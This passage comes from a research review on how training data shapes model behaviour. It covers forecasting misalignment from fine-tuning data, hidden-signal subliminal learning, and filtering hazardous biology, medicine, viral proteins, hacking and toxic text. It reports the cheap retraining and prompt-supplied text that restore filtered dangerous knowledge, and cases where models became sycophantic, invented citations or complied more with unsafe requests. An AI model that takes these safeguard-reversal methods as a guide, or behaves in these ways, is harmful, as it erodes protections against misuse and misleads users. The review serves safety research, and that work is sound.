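If all four signals are average, the forecast is 12 per cent. If coherence and breadth are both one standard deviation above average, z is −0.07 and the forecast rises to 48 per cent. Breadth is calculated from the coherence scores, so the two signals are nearly duplicates and the regression offsets one against the other. The negative weight on coherence therefore does not mean that coherent bad examples are safer. Removing coherence barely changes the results.

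### How good the forecasts are

Chen and colleagues score forecasts mainly with AUROC and the Brier score. AUROC measures ranking, as the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the failure emerged received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case in which it did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The Brier score also measures whether the probabilities are realistic. It is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the failure emerged and 0 if it did not, and lower is better.

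| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The same 22.3% forecast for every case | 0.5 | 0.173 |
| Frontier models, prompted directly | 0.48–0.65 | – |
| An open model fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| Frequency alone | 0.713 | 0.153 |
| Frequency and susceptibility, without reading the data | 0.736 | 0.148 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given all four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| All four signals in the logistic regression | 0.801 | 0.134 |

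The first row is a useful comparison that takes no skill. Someone who always forecasts 22.3 per cent has an error of 0.777 when the failure emerges and 0.223 when it does not, so the average squared error is:

0.223 × 0.777² + 0.777 × 0.223² ≈ 0.173

The four-signal forecaster's score of 0.134 is about a fifth lower, a moderate improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked cases almost as well with the same signals, but its probabilities were so poorly calibrated that it scored worse than the constant forecast.

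Half of the improvement over the constant forecast comes from knowing which failures are common. This helps little in choosing between datasets, because the overall frequency of sycophancy, for example, is the same whichever dataset is considered. Reading the data raised AUROC from 0.70 to 0.79 among cases about the same failure mode, but added nothing among cases about the same dataset. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their system mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is, with only a weak correction for the model.

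The 17 frontier models did badly when the researchers prompted them directly. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, reached an AUROC of 0.653, and asking each target model to forecast its own behaviour gave 0.448. Three frontier models made better forecasts when the researchers also showed them how weaker models behaved after fine-tuning on the same data. Their AUROC rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76, and most of the gain came from the first weaker model. A trial run on one small model therefore seems useful for predicting behaviour too, even though it can mislead on its own.

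A developer who acts on these forecasts also has to decide how high a probability should raise an alarm. On a test set with equal numbers of emerged and non-emerged cases, the four-signal forecaster was right 69.7 per cent of the time. If we assume it is equally accurate on both kinds of case, it would catch about 70 per cent of the failures that emerge and clear about 70 per cent of the cases in which none does. At the benchmark's base rate, failures emerge in 223 of every 1,000 cases. The forecaster would catch 156 of these and miss 67, and it would also raise false alarms in 233 of the other 777 cases. Only 40 per cent of its 389 alarms would be correct.

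The failures may be rarer outside a benchmark built to contain bad data. If they emerged in 5 per cent of cases, about 11 per cent of alarms would be correct. An alarm could justify looking at the dataset more closely or running a trial, but a developer who discarded every dataset that raised one would mostly discard harmless data.

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose which examples to remove, and the results depended on how they measured success. Their method removed 244 of 1,000 UltraChat examples. In the multiple-choice tests, training one small Qwen model on the unedited data increased its rate of misaligned answers by 2.05 percentage points, and filtering reduced that increase to 0.92 points. For GPT-4.1, filtering reduced the increase from 1.28 to 1.17 points, while removing 244 examples at random reduced it to 0.73.

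For the behavioural audit, the researchers used Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds long conversations with the model under test and another scores them from 1 to 10 for worrying behaviour. Over 1,500 conversations, GPT-4.1 averaged 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on the unedited data and 2.91 after training on the filtered data. The last two scores are too close to tell apart, perhaps partly because UltraChat contained little misalignment to remove. When the researchers added 100 sycophantic examples to 900 ordinary ones, filtering reduced the increase in misaligned answers by 26 per cent in one model and 59 per cent in another. They measured this only with the multiple-choice tests.

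### Simulating the training inside the model

GPT-5 can report only what can be found by reading the examples, so it would probably miss the hidden signals behind subliminal learning. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to detect such signals without reading the data for meaning. They used training examples written by models instructed to love pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and removed anything that people or language models could connect with the subject. The remaining examples were tasks such as continuing a list of numbers. A keyword search found nothing in them, and neither did GPT-4o, even when the prompt explained subliminal learning and described what to look for.

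Their method runs each training example through the model and records its hidden state, the list of numbers that the model computes at each layer, at the last token. It then averages these over the *n* examples:

h = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) ÷ n

The researchers next ask the untrained model a test question, such as who its favourite leader is, and add the average to its internal activity, *a*, at every layer:

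a′ = a + α × h

The coefficient α sets the strength of the addition. The prediction is the share of answers that mention the test's subject, such as Reagan, while the addition is in place. The addition is meant to imitate the effect of training without changing any parameters. For one model, a prediction took 449 seconds of processor time, and fine-tuning on the same panda data took 2,519.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B, as the percentage of answers that named the target.

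| Target | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

The first two predictions are close. For Reagan, the method predicted the right direction but understated the effect. It predicted 22 per cent, a mild preference, but the trained model named Reagan almost every time. For New York City, the method predicted that the preference would rise, but it fell sharply. Fine-tuning on ordinary data without the hidden signal also reduced that preference, to 0.8 per cent, so most of the fall came from the fine-tuning itself, which the method did not reproduce.

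Even the good predictions may look better than they should, because Wang and colleagues tried coefficients from 0 to 8 and selected the best result. In their appendix, they describe this as taking the largest coefficient at which the model still writes coherently. In one set of Reagan predictions, raising the coefficient from 2 to 3 reduced the result from about 20 per cent to almost zero, because the model had begun to write nonsense. They also reported a prediction as 0 if it differed from the original model by less than a threshold, which varied between models and tasks. A developer with a new dataset would need a rule for choosing both the coefficient and the threshold before knowing the dataset's actual effect.

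They also tried to predict how often Qwen3-14B would comply with harmful requests after training on four datasets that either had no harmful content or contained code. The rate was 40.75 per cent before training and between 41.85 and 47.85 per cent afterwards. The predictions were off by 4.0 percentage points on average, compared with 4.2 for a prediction of no change.

### Comparing preferred and rejected answers

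Both methods test for a failure that someone has already specified. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) instead use the data to find candidate failures. They studied preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which respond to a recognisable concept such as refusal or bold type. They ran it over both answers in each pair and grouped features that often occurred together. If a group is more active in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, training will probably strengthen it. They also looked for groups that were favoured only for certain kinds of prompt, since rewarding a model for refusing dangerous requests is very different from rewarding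 it for refusing ordinary ones.

The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, the data used to post-train Olmo 3, and compared its answers before and after preference tuning. Predictions for whole groups of features accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in how much they changed (an R² of 0.9). For patterns tied to particular prompts, the figure was 58 per cent, probably because each kind of prompt often made up only about 0.1 per cent of the data. These results are much better than those of the other two methods, but the task is also easier because the researchers predicted changes in internal features on prompts from the same dataset. Those changes need not correspond to changes in harm.

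They did, however, confirm some predictions about the model's behaviour. Their method indicated that many Dolci pairs rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and on standard tests the model did become less likely to refuse such requests after preference tuning. It also became more sycophantic about speculative physics and added more web links, almost all of them invented, to answers on sensitive subjects. A general sycophancy test could miss a fault as narrow as the physics one. On such tests, the model had scored high before preference tuning and changed only slightly afterwards.

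In a separate experiment, Bhalla and colleagues rewrote the answers to 5 per cent of prompts to mention goblins. The model trained on these answers discussed goblins in half of its own answers on one set of tests. The share of training examples with a trait is therefore a poor guide to how often the model will show it, which is one reason to forecast the effect instead of just counting examples.

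### Applying forecasts to pretraining

A developer choosing pretraining data can't use these three forecasting methods as they stand, because they measure the answers, hidden states or features of a model that has already been trained. Before pretraining, a model's parameters are random, so these measurements would be meaningless. The developer could instead measure an earlier model, or a checkpoint from the first days of the run. Chen and colleagues propose forecasting from early checkpoints but have not tried it.

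The size of the data is another obstacle. GPT-5 could search all 1,000 examples in each dataset, and it normally read 100 to 200 of them. In Tülu 3's post-training data, about 250 examples out of 940,000 taught the model to deny real inventions, and a random sample of 200 would have had about a 5 per cent chance of including any of them. Pretraining datasets are much larger still.

Forecasts would also save the most time in pretraining. If fine-tuning on a candidate dataset takes less than an hour, a developer may as well fine-tune the model and test it, which gives a better answer than any forecast. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took weeks, so an accurate warning beforehand would have been far more useful. So far, the evidence for these forecasts comes from fine-tuning.

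Trial runs and most of the forecasts require somebody to name a failure in advance. A small model reveals a harm only if somebody tests for it, and *From Data to Behavior* would find the preference for Reagan only if somebody thought to ask about leaders. The method of Bhalla and colleagues can find a pattern that nobody was looking for, but a person still has to read the description and recognise the pattern as harmful. Chen and colleagues suggest using their breadth score to flag a dataset that would cause some kind of misbehaviour, without specifying which. They could test this by hiding several failure modes from the forecaster and checking whether it still flags the dataset, but they leave that experiment to future work.

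## Removing dangerous technical knowledge from the data

When choosing training data, developers can best foresee harms that require specialised knowledge found in recognisable documents. Biological weapons are probably the clearest case. Making one requires an understanding of particular pathogens and laboratory methods, which a model learns about mainly from research papers and textbooks. Before training, developers can be fairly confident that removing such documents will reduce the model's knowledge of the subject. They will find it harder to predict the size of the reduction, how easily other people could supply the missing knowledge, and how much harmless science the filter will also remove.

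### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with and without documents on hazardous biology, then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. Most of the researchers worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, or the UK AI Security Institute. They wanted a safeguard for open-weight models that would survive retraining, because a few hundred steps or fewer had been enough to defeat the safeguards developers add after pretraining.

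Their filter has two stages. The first flags any document that contains at least two of the key terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Looking up words takes little computation, and more than 90 per cent of documents pass without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier scores the flagged documents, and the filter removes those above a threshold. The researchers trained the classifier on about 198,000 examples, including hazardous and ordinary biology that experts had labelled. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 processors, and the classifier used about 0.83 per cent as much computation as training one model.

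The researchers used only the word list on the 500 billion tokens of pretraining data, choosing to remove too much rather than too little. They removed every document it flagged, which was 8.42 per cent of the total. They tried two versions of the filter on the 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The word list alone removed 9.36 per cent of those documents, and adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96 per cent. Because the classifier cleared almost half of what the word list had flagged, many of the documents removed from the pretraining data were probably harmless too.

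Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers repeated some documents in the filtered data to reach that total. After this training, the unfiltered model could correctly answer half the questions in WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP test, so it had learned some of the hazardous knowledge that filtering was meant to keep out. The models were weak for their size, and the researchers did not train them as assistants.

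O'Brien and colleagues tested the models in two ways. In the first test, the researchers gave the model a question with four possible answers, and it picked one. In the second, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the answers together. Filtered models did no better than chance on the second test. On the first, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text. Their filtering still had a much larger effect than Anthropic's 2025 filter, which removed about a third of the above-chance score.

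The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on common sense, reading comprehension and 53 school and university subjects outside biology. They also retained their knowledge of high-school and college biology. But the researchers left virology and medical genetics out of the test of harmless biology because those subjects overlap too much with the hazardous questions. A filter of this kind would do most of its accidental damage in those subjects, and the experiment didn't measure how much knowledge of ordinary viruses the filtered models had lost.

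### Putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues tested how durable the filtering was by retraining the models on about 300 million tokens of text on hazardous biology, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the models with post-training safeguards. They also still lacked the hazardous knowledge after retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text, which quickly undid circuit breaking. A post-training safeguard mostly covers up knowledge that is still in the parameters, so a little further training can expose it again, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject.

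Teaching a model the knowledge that was filtered out of its training data may not cost much. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such retraining run costs about $50 in computing time, and that reversing the safeguard costs under $100. O'Brien and colleagues report that their models resisted this amount of retraining, so the second figure may be too low. But they agree that the amount was not large, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands.

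An attacker may find suitable training documents harder to get than computing time. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, even though their contents are fairly harmless. The researchers suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help to assemble good training material. Nobody has measured how the effort put into such a collection affects what a model learns from it, so we can only guess how much protection the difficulty of assembling one provides.

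An attacker can also put the missing information in the prompt instead of retraining the model. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked the models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when they had the abstract, because they had lost facts but could still read a biology paper. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, so it complemented filtering. No combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

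O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find a paper with a search tool can read it without a model's help. That seems right for a single fact, but less convincing for a task that involves combining many papers, where explanation and planning may be most of what a novice lacks. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a later series of online notes, O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but won't keep working as models become more capable.

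The team also tried replacing the missing knowledge with false knowledge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two versions of the hazardous documents, one with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice and one with drastic changes and constant references to school-level cell biology. The researchers added these documents to the midtraining data, expecting them to make the filtered models harder to retrain. The models learned the real material slightly more slowly, but they often scored higher on the hazardous questions than without the false documents. Because the documents were false, the researchers suspect they raised scores by making the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well. An earlier, smaller test of the idea at Anthropic had succeeded, so a developer relying on that test would have expected the opposite result.

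### Filtering parts of a document

The token filter that Rathi and Radford built is more selective than removing every document with two suspicious words. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They wanted to train a model that knew no medicine but still knew related biology.

To label individual tokens, the researchers ran documents through an existing language model and used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from its internal activity. Other models described the features and picked out about 600 that responded to medical text. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that all of "insert the catheter" would count, not just "catheter".

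This procedure was too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so they trained a smaller classifier to imitate its labels. The classifier combines a language model that reads forwards with one that reads backwards, so it can use the text on both sides of a word. With 224 million parameters in each direction, it reached an F1 of 0.894 on web pages.

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data, and expressed the effect of filtering as a slowdown:

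slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest model, document filtering slowed the learning of medical text by a factor of about 30, and hiding the medical tokens slowed it by a factor of more than 7,000. With those tokens hidden, the model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. The exact number deserves some caution because the computation used for the models varied by a factor of only about 100, so the estimate probably depends on extending the trend well below the smallest model trained.

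Filtered models with 1.8 billion parameters scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and token filtering slightly reduced their biology scores. When the models with token filtering wrote free-form answers to ordinary people's health questions, they were correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. An unfiltered model gets better at medicine as its size increases, while a filtered one has much less to learn from. Small trial runs would therefore understate how well this precaution works, although they can also miss harms that appear in larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a very large model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. A model with 1.8 billion parameters is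 far too small to test whether this would happen.

Token filtering also made retraining harder. For the largest models, an attacker needed about 13 times as much medical text to restore the lost ability after token filtering as after unlearning, a post-training method for removing knowledge. After document filtering, the attacker needed only 1.5 times as much as after unlearning, a much smaller advantage than in the Deep Ignorance experiment. It is hard to tell which result is more typical, because the two teams compared their filters with different post-training methods, and Rathi and Radford were removing all of medicine.

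A developer may still want the assistant to refuse questions about the missing subject, because a model that lacks the knowledge can give confident but false answers. After some training to refuse medical questions, the models with hidden medical tokens refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and still answered ordinary requests. The models with filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think a token-filtered model learns to recognise words it has hardly seen. If so, it would struggle to treat two removed subjects differently, and their filtered models did have trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

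### Mistakes in the labels

Labels for a dangerous subject will contain mistakes, and few people are qualified to correct them. Rathi and Radford tested the effect of such mistakes by randomly flipping some of their classifier's decisions. A small increase in errors weakened the filter considerably, though further errors made less difference. Even the best classifier disagreed with the original labels on 11 per cent of tokens, so the main results already include a fair amount of error.

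Their other tests were more encouraging. They trained the token classifier on whole sentences or documents labelled as medical, and it was only slightly worse than one trained on token labels. They also trained stronger classifiers on labels produced by weaker ones. The stronger token classifier outperformed the weaker one, but the stronger document classifier did worse than the one that labelled its data. It may therefore be enough to start with an expert marking a few thousand pages as hazardous, without labelling individual words.

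Random flips are probably less harmful than the mistakes a real filter makes. A classifier that misses one medical word in ten at random leaves only scattered fragments for the model to see, but a classifier with the same average error rate could fail to recognise a whole branch of medicine, which the model can then read in full. A developer would do better to check the misses subject by subject than to rely on one overall score.

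### Protein models

Filtering has also become the usual safeguard for protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a chatbot learns from sentences. Biologists use these models to predict how a mutation will change a protein. The models could also help someone design a more dangerous virus, so the developers of ESM3-open and Evo 2, two biological models with public weights, left many viral sequences out of the training data.

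Maiwald and colleagues tested how well this works in a study published in October 2026. They trained versions of the ESM-2 model with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8 per cent of the entries in the database. Their narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11 per cent.

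The filters had more effect on larger models, as they did in text. Growing from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the correlation between the unfiltered model's predictions and laboratory measurements of viral mutations by 0.196. For a model trained without viral proteins, the gain was only 0.071. The two models improved almost equally on non-viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but damaged the prediction of viral sequences only about 1.6 times as much.

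The loss in performance varied widely between virus families, however. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for over three-quarters of the largest model's loss in predicting viral sequences. Its performance on mutations hardly changed for the family that includes influenza. The unfiltered models had been best at retroviruses, so their performance had the most room to fall there. Someone who looked only at the average could wrongly conclude that the filter was effective for every virus.

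Maiwald and colleagues also restored the models' performance cheaply by retraining them on the missing sequences. The table shows how much computation and money the models with the widest filter needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting one group of viral proteins. An exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations, and the costs are based on a price of $4 an hour per processor.

| Parameters | Computation (exaFLOPs) | Approximate cost |
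|---|---|---|
| 35 million | under 0.04 | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

The cost rises with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it could become an obstacle for much larger models. It would have to rise a lot, since even a hundred times the highest figure is under $8,000. Most of the sequences are also public, so the attacker wouldn't face the shortage of documents that O'Brien and colleagues relied on.

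When the researchers filtered out only some virus families, the model's performance suffered mainly on those families, so training on the others had not made up for the missing sequences. But further training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which no filter would have excluded, closed 63 per cent of the filtered model's original gap on viral mutations, and 33 per cent on a separate set of viral measurements. Harmless data can therefore restore part of a missing ability, at least in proteins, where the same physical rules apply to viral and human molecules.

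### What developers have done

Companies rarely publish enough to show whether their filters work. According to a summary of EleutherAI's 2025 experiment, *Deep Ignorance*, no developer had precisely reported how its filtering affected a model's capabilities.

OpenAI did publish a partial comparison for its open-weight model gpt-oss, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Before releasing the model, OpenAI trained it to be as good as they could make it at hazardous biology and hacking, to see what a capable attacker might achieve. The resulting model was weaker overall than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk, and this contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

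OpenAI reused an earlier filter for weapons-related text on gpt-oss's pretraining data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss and o4-mini to stop refusing requests, then compared them. The two models had similar general ability, but o4-mini had not had the same reduction in biology data. The researchers expected o4-mini to be better at biology, but it wasn't.

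Casper and colleagues cite this as a case in which filtering was ineffective. But the comparison tested only halving the biology data, which still leaves a great many virology papers in the training set, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed every document that their word list flagged. The two models compared may also have differed in other ways that affected their knowledge of biology. The result is good evidence that a developer can't assume a moderate reduction will have any effect, but weak evidence about thorough removal. Wallace and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring, because it may mean that an attacker would gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology. But if the missing data made so little difference, leaving it out also provided little protection.

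The most detailed figures on cyber security come from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot found material on hacking and finding software flaws in the midtraining data and the reinforcement-learning tasks. It removed this material from both and kept the general programming content. A test version without these precautions scored 90.5 per cent at finding and exploiting flaws in a controlled environment, compared with 81.0 per cent for the released model.

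In Moonshot's own test, the released model failed twice as often but still succeeded about four times in five. A drop of that size might frustrate a long attack in which every step has to work, but it would hardly stop someone who can try again. The newspaper did not report any similar removal from the pretraining data, from which the model could have learned much of the same material.

Moonshot's stated aim was the modest one of not releasing weights for a model more capable of cyber attacks than any existing one. That may not have been difficult, because The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that an independent British test had found the previous model, Kimi K3, far behind the leading models in this area.

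The Kimi case also shows that filtering documents is not enough, because in reinforcement learning a model can learn to exploit a flaw by trying things until something works, without reading any description of the technique. A developer who wants to limit this ability has to review the practice tasks as well as the documents, and many of the relevant tasks will look like ordinary debugging.

### What the tests miss

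The case for filtering hazardous biology depends heavily on proxy evaluations, tests that stand in for a harm nobody can safely measure. O'Brien and colleagues found a weakness in the most widely used one, WMDP-Bio: someone who always chose the longest answer would score 46 per cent, compared with 25 for random guessing. They had trained their unfiltered model until it scored 50 per cent, only four points higher than the longest-answer strategy.

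The researchers tried to fix the test by discarding questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions. Their second form of the test never shows the model the options together, which makes guessing harder still. The two forms sometimes gave different results. For example, an attack on the models' internal activity raised scores when the options were visible but did little when they weren't, perhaps because it improved guessing rather than knowledge. The rewritten false documents may have raised scores for the same reason. A filtered model might therefore know even less than its multiple-choice score suggests.

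A better set of questions would still test facts rather than practical skill. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did very well on written questions about biological expertise but remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. If most people fail because they lack practical skill, removing facts could lower a test score without changing how many people could succeed. Conversely, a filter might remove the one detail that a novice couldn't find elsewhere and hardly change the average score over a thousand questions.

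In the Deep Ignorance experiment, the filter's word list came from the WMDP collection of hazardous documents. The researchers retrained the models on the same collection and took their questions from the matching test. All three therefore reflect one group of experts' idea of what is dangerous, so the test also can't reveal a hazard that those experts overlooked. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to define the boundary of dangerous knowledge themselves. A developer could get some protection against such oversights by asking different experts to write the test, without showing them the filter.

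### How precise can a filter be?

Researchers disagree about whether a filter can remove enough dangerous knowledge without removing too much science. Jerry Wei, who works on misuse at Anthropic, has publicly explained why the company did not adopt filtering as its answer to chemical and biological weapons. Removing only text directly about such weapons had a fairly small effect on what models could do. Broader filtering gave mixed results, and Wei expects that effective filtering would remove so much biology and chemistry that models would become much less useful to scientists. He also expects filtering to matter less as models do their own research with search tools. Anthropic preferred to check a model's inputs and outputs with classifiers, which it can update when someone finds a way around them.

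A co-author of the Deep Ignorance paper replied on a forum that this account left out too much to settle the question. The missing details included how elaborate the filters were, how much harmless knowledge each one removed, and whether Anthropic had run full experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. Also missing was whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on nearby subjects. The co-author's team had found that replacing them with general biology documents prevented most of the loss in ordinary biology knowledge.

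Another participant argued that even a perfect filter leaves a model that can use tools to look up what it doesn't know. The developer would then need some way to stop the model from using what it finds, and that safeguard would make the filter unnecessary. This argument has some force when a company runs its own model and can monitor its use, but much less for open-weight models, whose users can switch off any monitoring. Rathi and Radford give another reason to keep the filter, which is that a model without the knowledge has to reason at length before it can answer, giving a monitor more text in which to notice the danger.

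The two sides' results are compatible. O'Brien and colleagues showed that a small model can lose textbook facts about hazardous biology and keep college biology. Wei asked whether a much stronger model with search tools would still help someone make a weapon, which is a far harder standard for filtering to meet. To settle the dispute, someone would have to train large models with progressively wider filters and publish how much dangerous ability and useful science each one lost. Rathi and Radford did this for medicine, but their models had only 521 million parameters.

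The evidence on narrow filters is mixed. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that removing a whole scientific field is a more durable safeguard than removing a niche topic, which fits Wei's experience. The protein models are a partial exception, since a filter covering 0.1% of the data had more than half the effect of one covering 5%. That may be because a protein database records which virus each entry came from, so the filter can use exact labels that web pages don't have.

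Computer security is probably the subject where dangerous knowledge is hardest to separate from useful knowledge. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, and they give offensive and defensive security as their example. An engineer has to find a flaw before fixing it, and may have to exploit it to show that it matters. Moonshot's test combined finding flaws with exploiting them, so some of the 9.5 points that Kimi K3.1 Pro lost probably reflect skills that defenders need too. The News International gives no separate figure for defensive work.

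A developer that controls access to its model may not need to withhold the same knowledge from every user. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and adding the removed data back for a version that only trusted users can access. Anthropic has tested removable modules for dual-use knowledge, which work about as well as filtering. The developer of an open-weight model has to choose one version for everyone who downloads it, so virologists get the same model as the people the filter is meant to stop.

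## Deciding whether to remove, keep, label or add data that shapes behaviour

A developer who removes virology papers wants a model that knows less virology. With toxic text (insults, threats and slurs), the developer wants a model that doesn't write abuse but can still recognise it, because it may have to help a moderator sort comments or notice that a user wants help bullying somebody. A model trained on very little abuse may be worse at recognising it. The same problem arises with prejudice and with harmful dispositions such as deceit.

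Besides removing the text, a developer can therefore label it, rewrite it, add examples of better behaviour, or keep it and rely on later training to control its effects.

### Removing toxic text

Two early sets of experiments measured how filtering training data for toxicity affects a model. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters at DeepMind on the web collection C4. They scored each document with Perspective API and removed those that scored above one of three thresholds, keeping 85, 57 or 22 per cent of the documents. Each model then continued each of a large set of prompts 25 times. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which Perspective API scored at least one continuation as toxic.

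| Model | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All documents kept | 44 | 87 |
| 85% of documents kept | 28 | 63 |
| 57% kept | 20 | 56 |
| 22% kept | 17 | 41 |
| All documents kept, output filtered | 5 | 31 |

For the last row, the researchers left the training data alone and filtered what the model wrote. The model produced up to four continuations at a time, and a separate classifier chose the first one it rated clean, or the least toxic if none passed. Filtering the output worked better than discarding nearly four-fifths of the training documents, and a developer can adjust the filter after training. However, anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter.

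The strictest data filter made the model about as poor at predicting web text as an unfiltered model a third of its size. The filtered model's error rose by 7 per cent on the least toxic documents and by 34 per cent on the most toxic. Welbl and colleagues also trained a toxicity detector on each model's internal activity, and the detector's F1 score fell from 0.78 to 0.73 with the strictest filter. That loss is modest, but it affects an ability a developer would need for controlling toxicity later.

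The filters also harmed the model's handling of African American English more than its handling of tweets in white-aligned English. African American English made up only 0.07 per cent of C4 documents, and the unfiltered model already predicted it less well. Among ethnic groups, the filters most harmed the model's predictions of text about Hispanic Americans, but the unfiltered model had predicted that text best, so a developer could not have found the group most at risk by looking for the original model's weaknesses.

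*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) also reports that reducing toxicity makes models worse at African American English, and attributes this to bias in the data used to classify toxicity. If so, a better classifier would prevent much of the harm to dialects. It would not solve the problem of recognising abuse, because even a perfect filter would remove the examples from which a model learns what abuse looks like.

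Human raters confirmed that the filtered models wrote less toxic text, but they disagreed with most of the high toxicity scores that remained after strong filtering. When the most heavily filtered model wrote something that Perspective API scored as probably toxic, the text contained the word "gay" 30 per cent of the time. A developer who kept tightening the filter to lower the score could end up mainly removing harmless text about gay people.

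*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) found a similar trade-off in models with 1.5 billion parameters. Removing more toxic text from C4 made the models write less toxic text but also made them worse at identifying it. The researchers had fine-tuned every model on examples of the identification task before testing it, so this fine-tuning did not make up for what was missing from pretraining.

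Toxicity filtering also made the models worse at answering questions on unrelated subjects. Average performance fell by 0.7 per cent when the filter kept 95 per cent of the data, and by 2.7 per cent when it kept 61 per cent. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that having less data may explain this. But when they removed the *least* toxic 8 per cent instead, question answering improved by 1.7 per cent, and the model identified toxicity better than any of the others.

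Part of the reason may be that toxic documents are often well written. In the collections that Longpre and colleagues studied, the more toxic documents scored higher for quality on average. Books scored high on both measures, since they are carefully edited and often contain swearing and sex. Removing books from another collection, the Pile, reduced toxic writing by about 6 per cent but also made the model worse at answering questions and slightly worse at identifying toxicity.

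### Keeping toxic text for later training to work on

If removing toxic text makes a model worse at recognising toxicity, a developer might do better to keep that text, or even add more, and suppress toxic behaviour after pretraining. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that a model with a clearer internal representation of toxicity is easier to correct.

Their argument starts from the way a network stores concepts. Many concepts correspond to directions in its internal activity, and when there are more concepts than dimensions, some directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

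entanglement of *i* = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ|, for all *j* other than *i*

Each *v* is a direction of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means the concept's direction is perpendicular to every other concept's direction, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another concept's direction. If toxicity overlaps with an unrelated concept, pushing the model away from toxicity also disturbs the other concept.

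The researchers tested this in a tiny network that had to learn 12 patterns and store them in 4 dimensions. Even with ideal spacing, the average entanglement could not fall below √((12 − 4) ÷ (11 × 4)), or about 0.43. Patterns rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest. As the researchers added examples of them, their entanglement fell towards the other patterns' average of about 0.8.

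They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Each version's training data had the same amount of text from C4, about 20 billion tokens, and a varying amount of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of 5, and they trained two models at each level.

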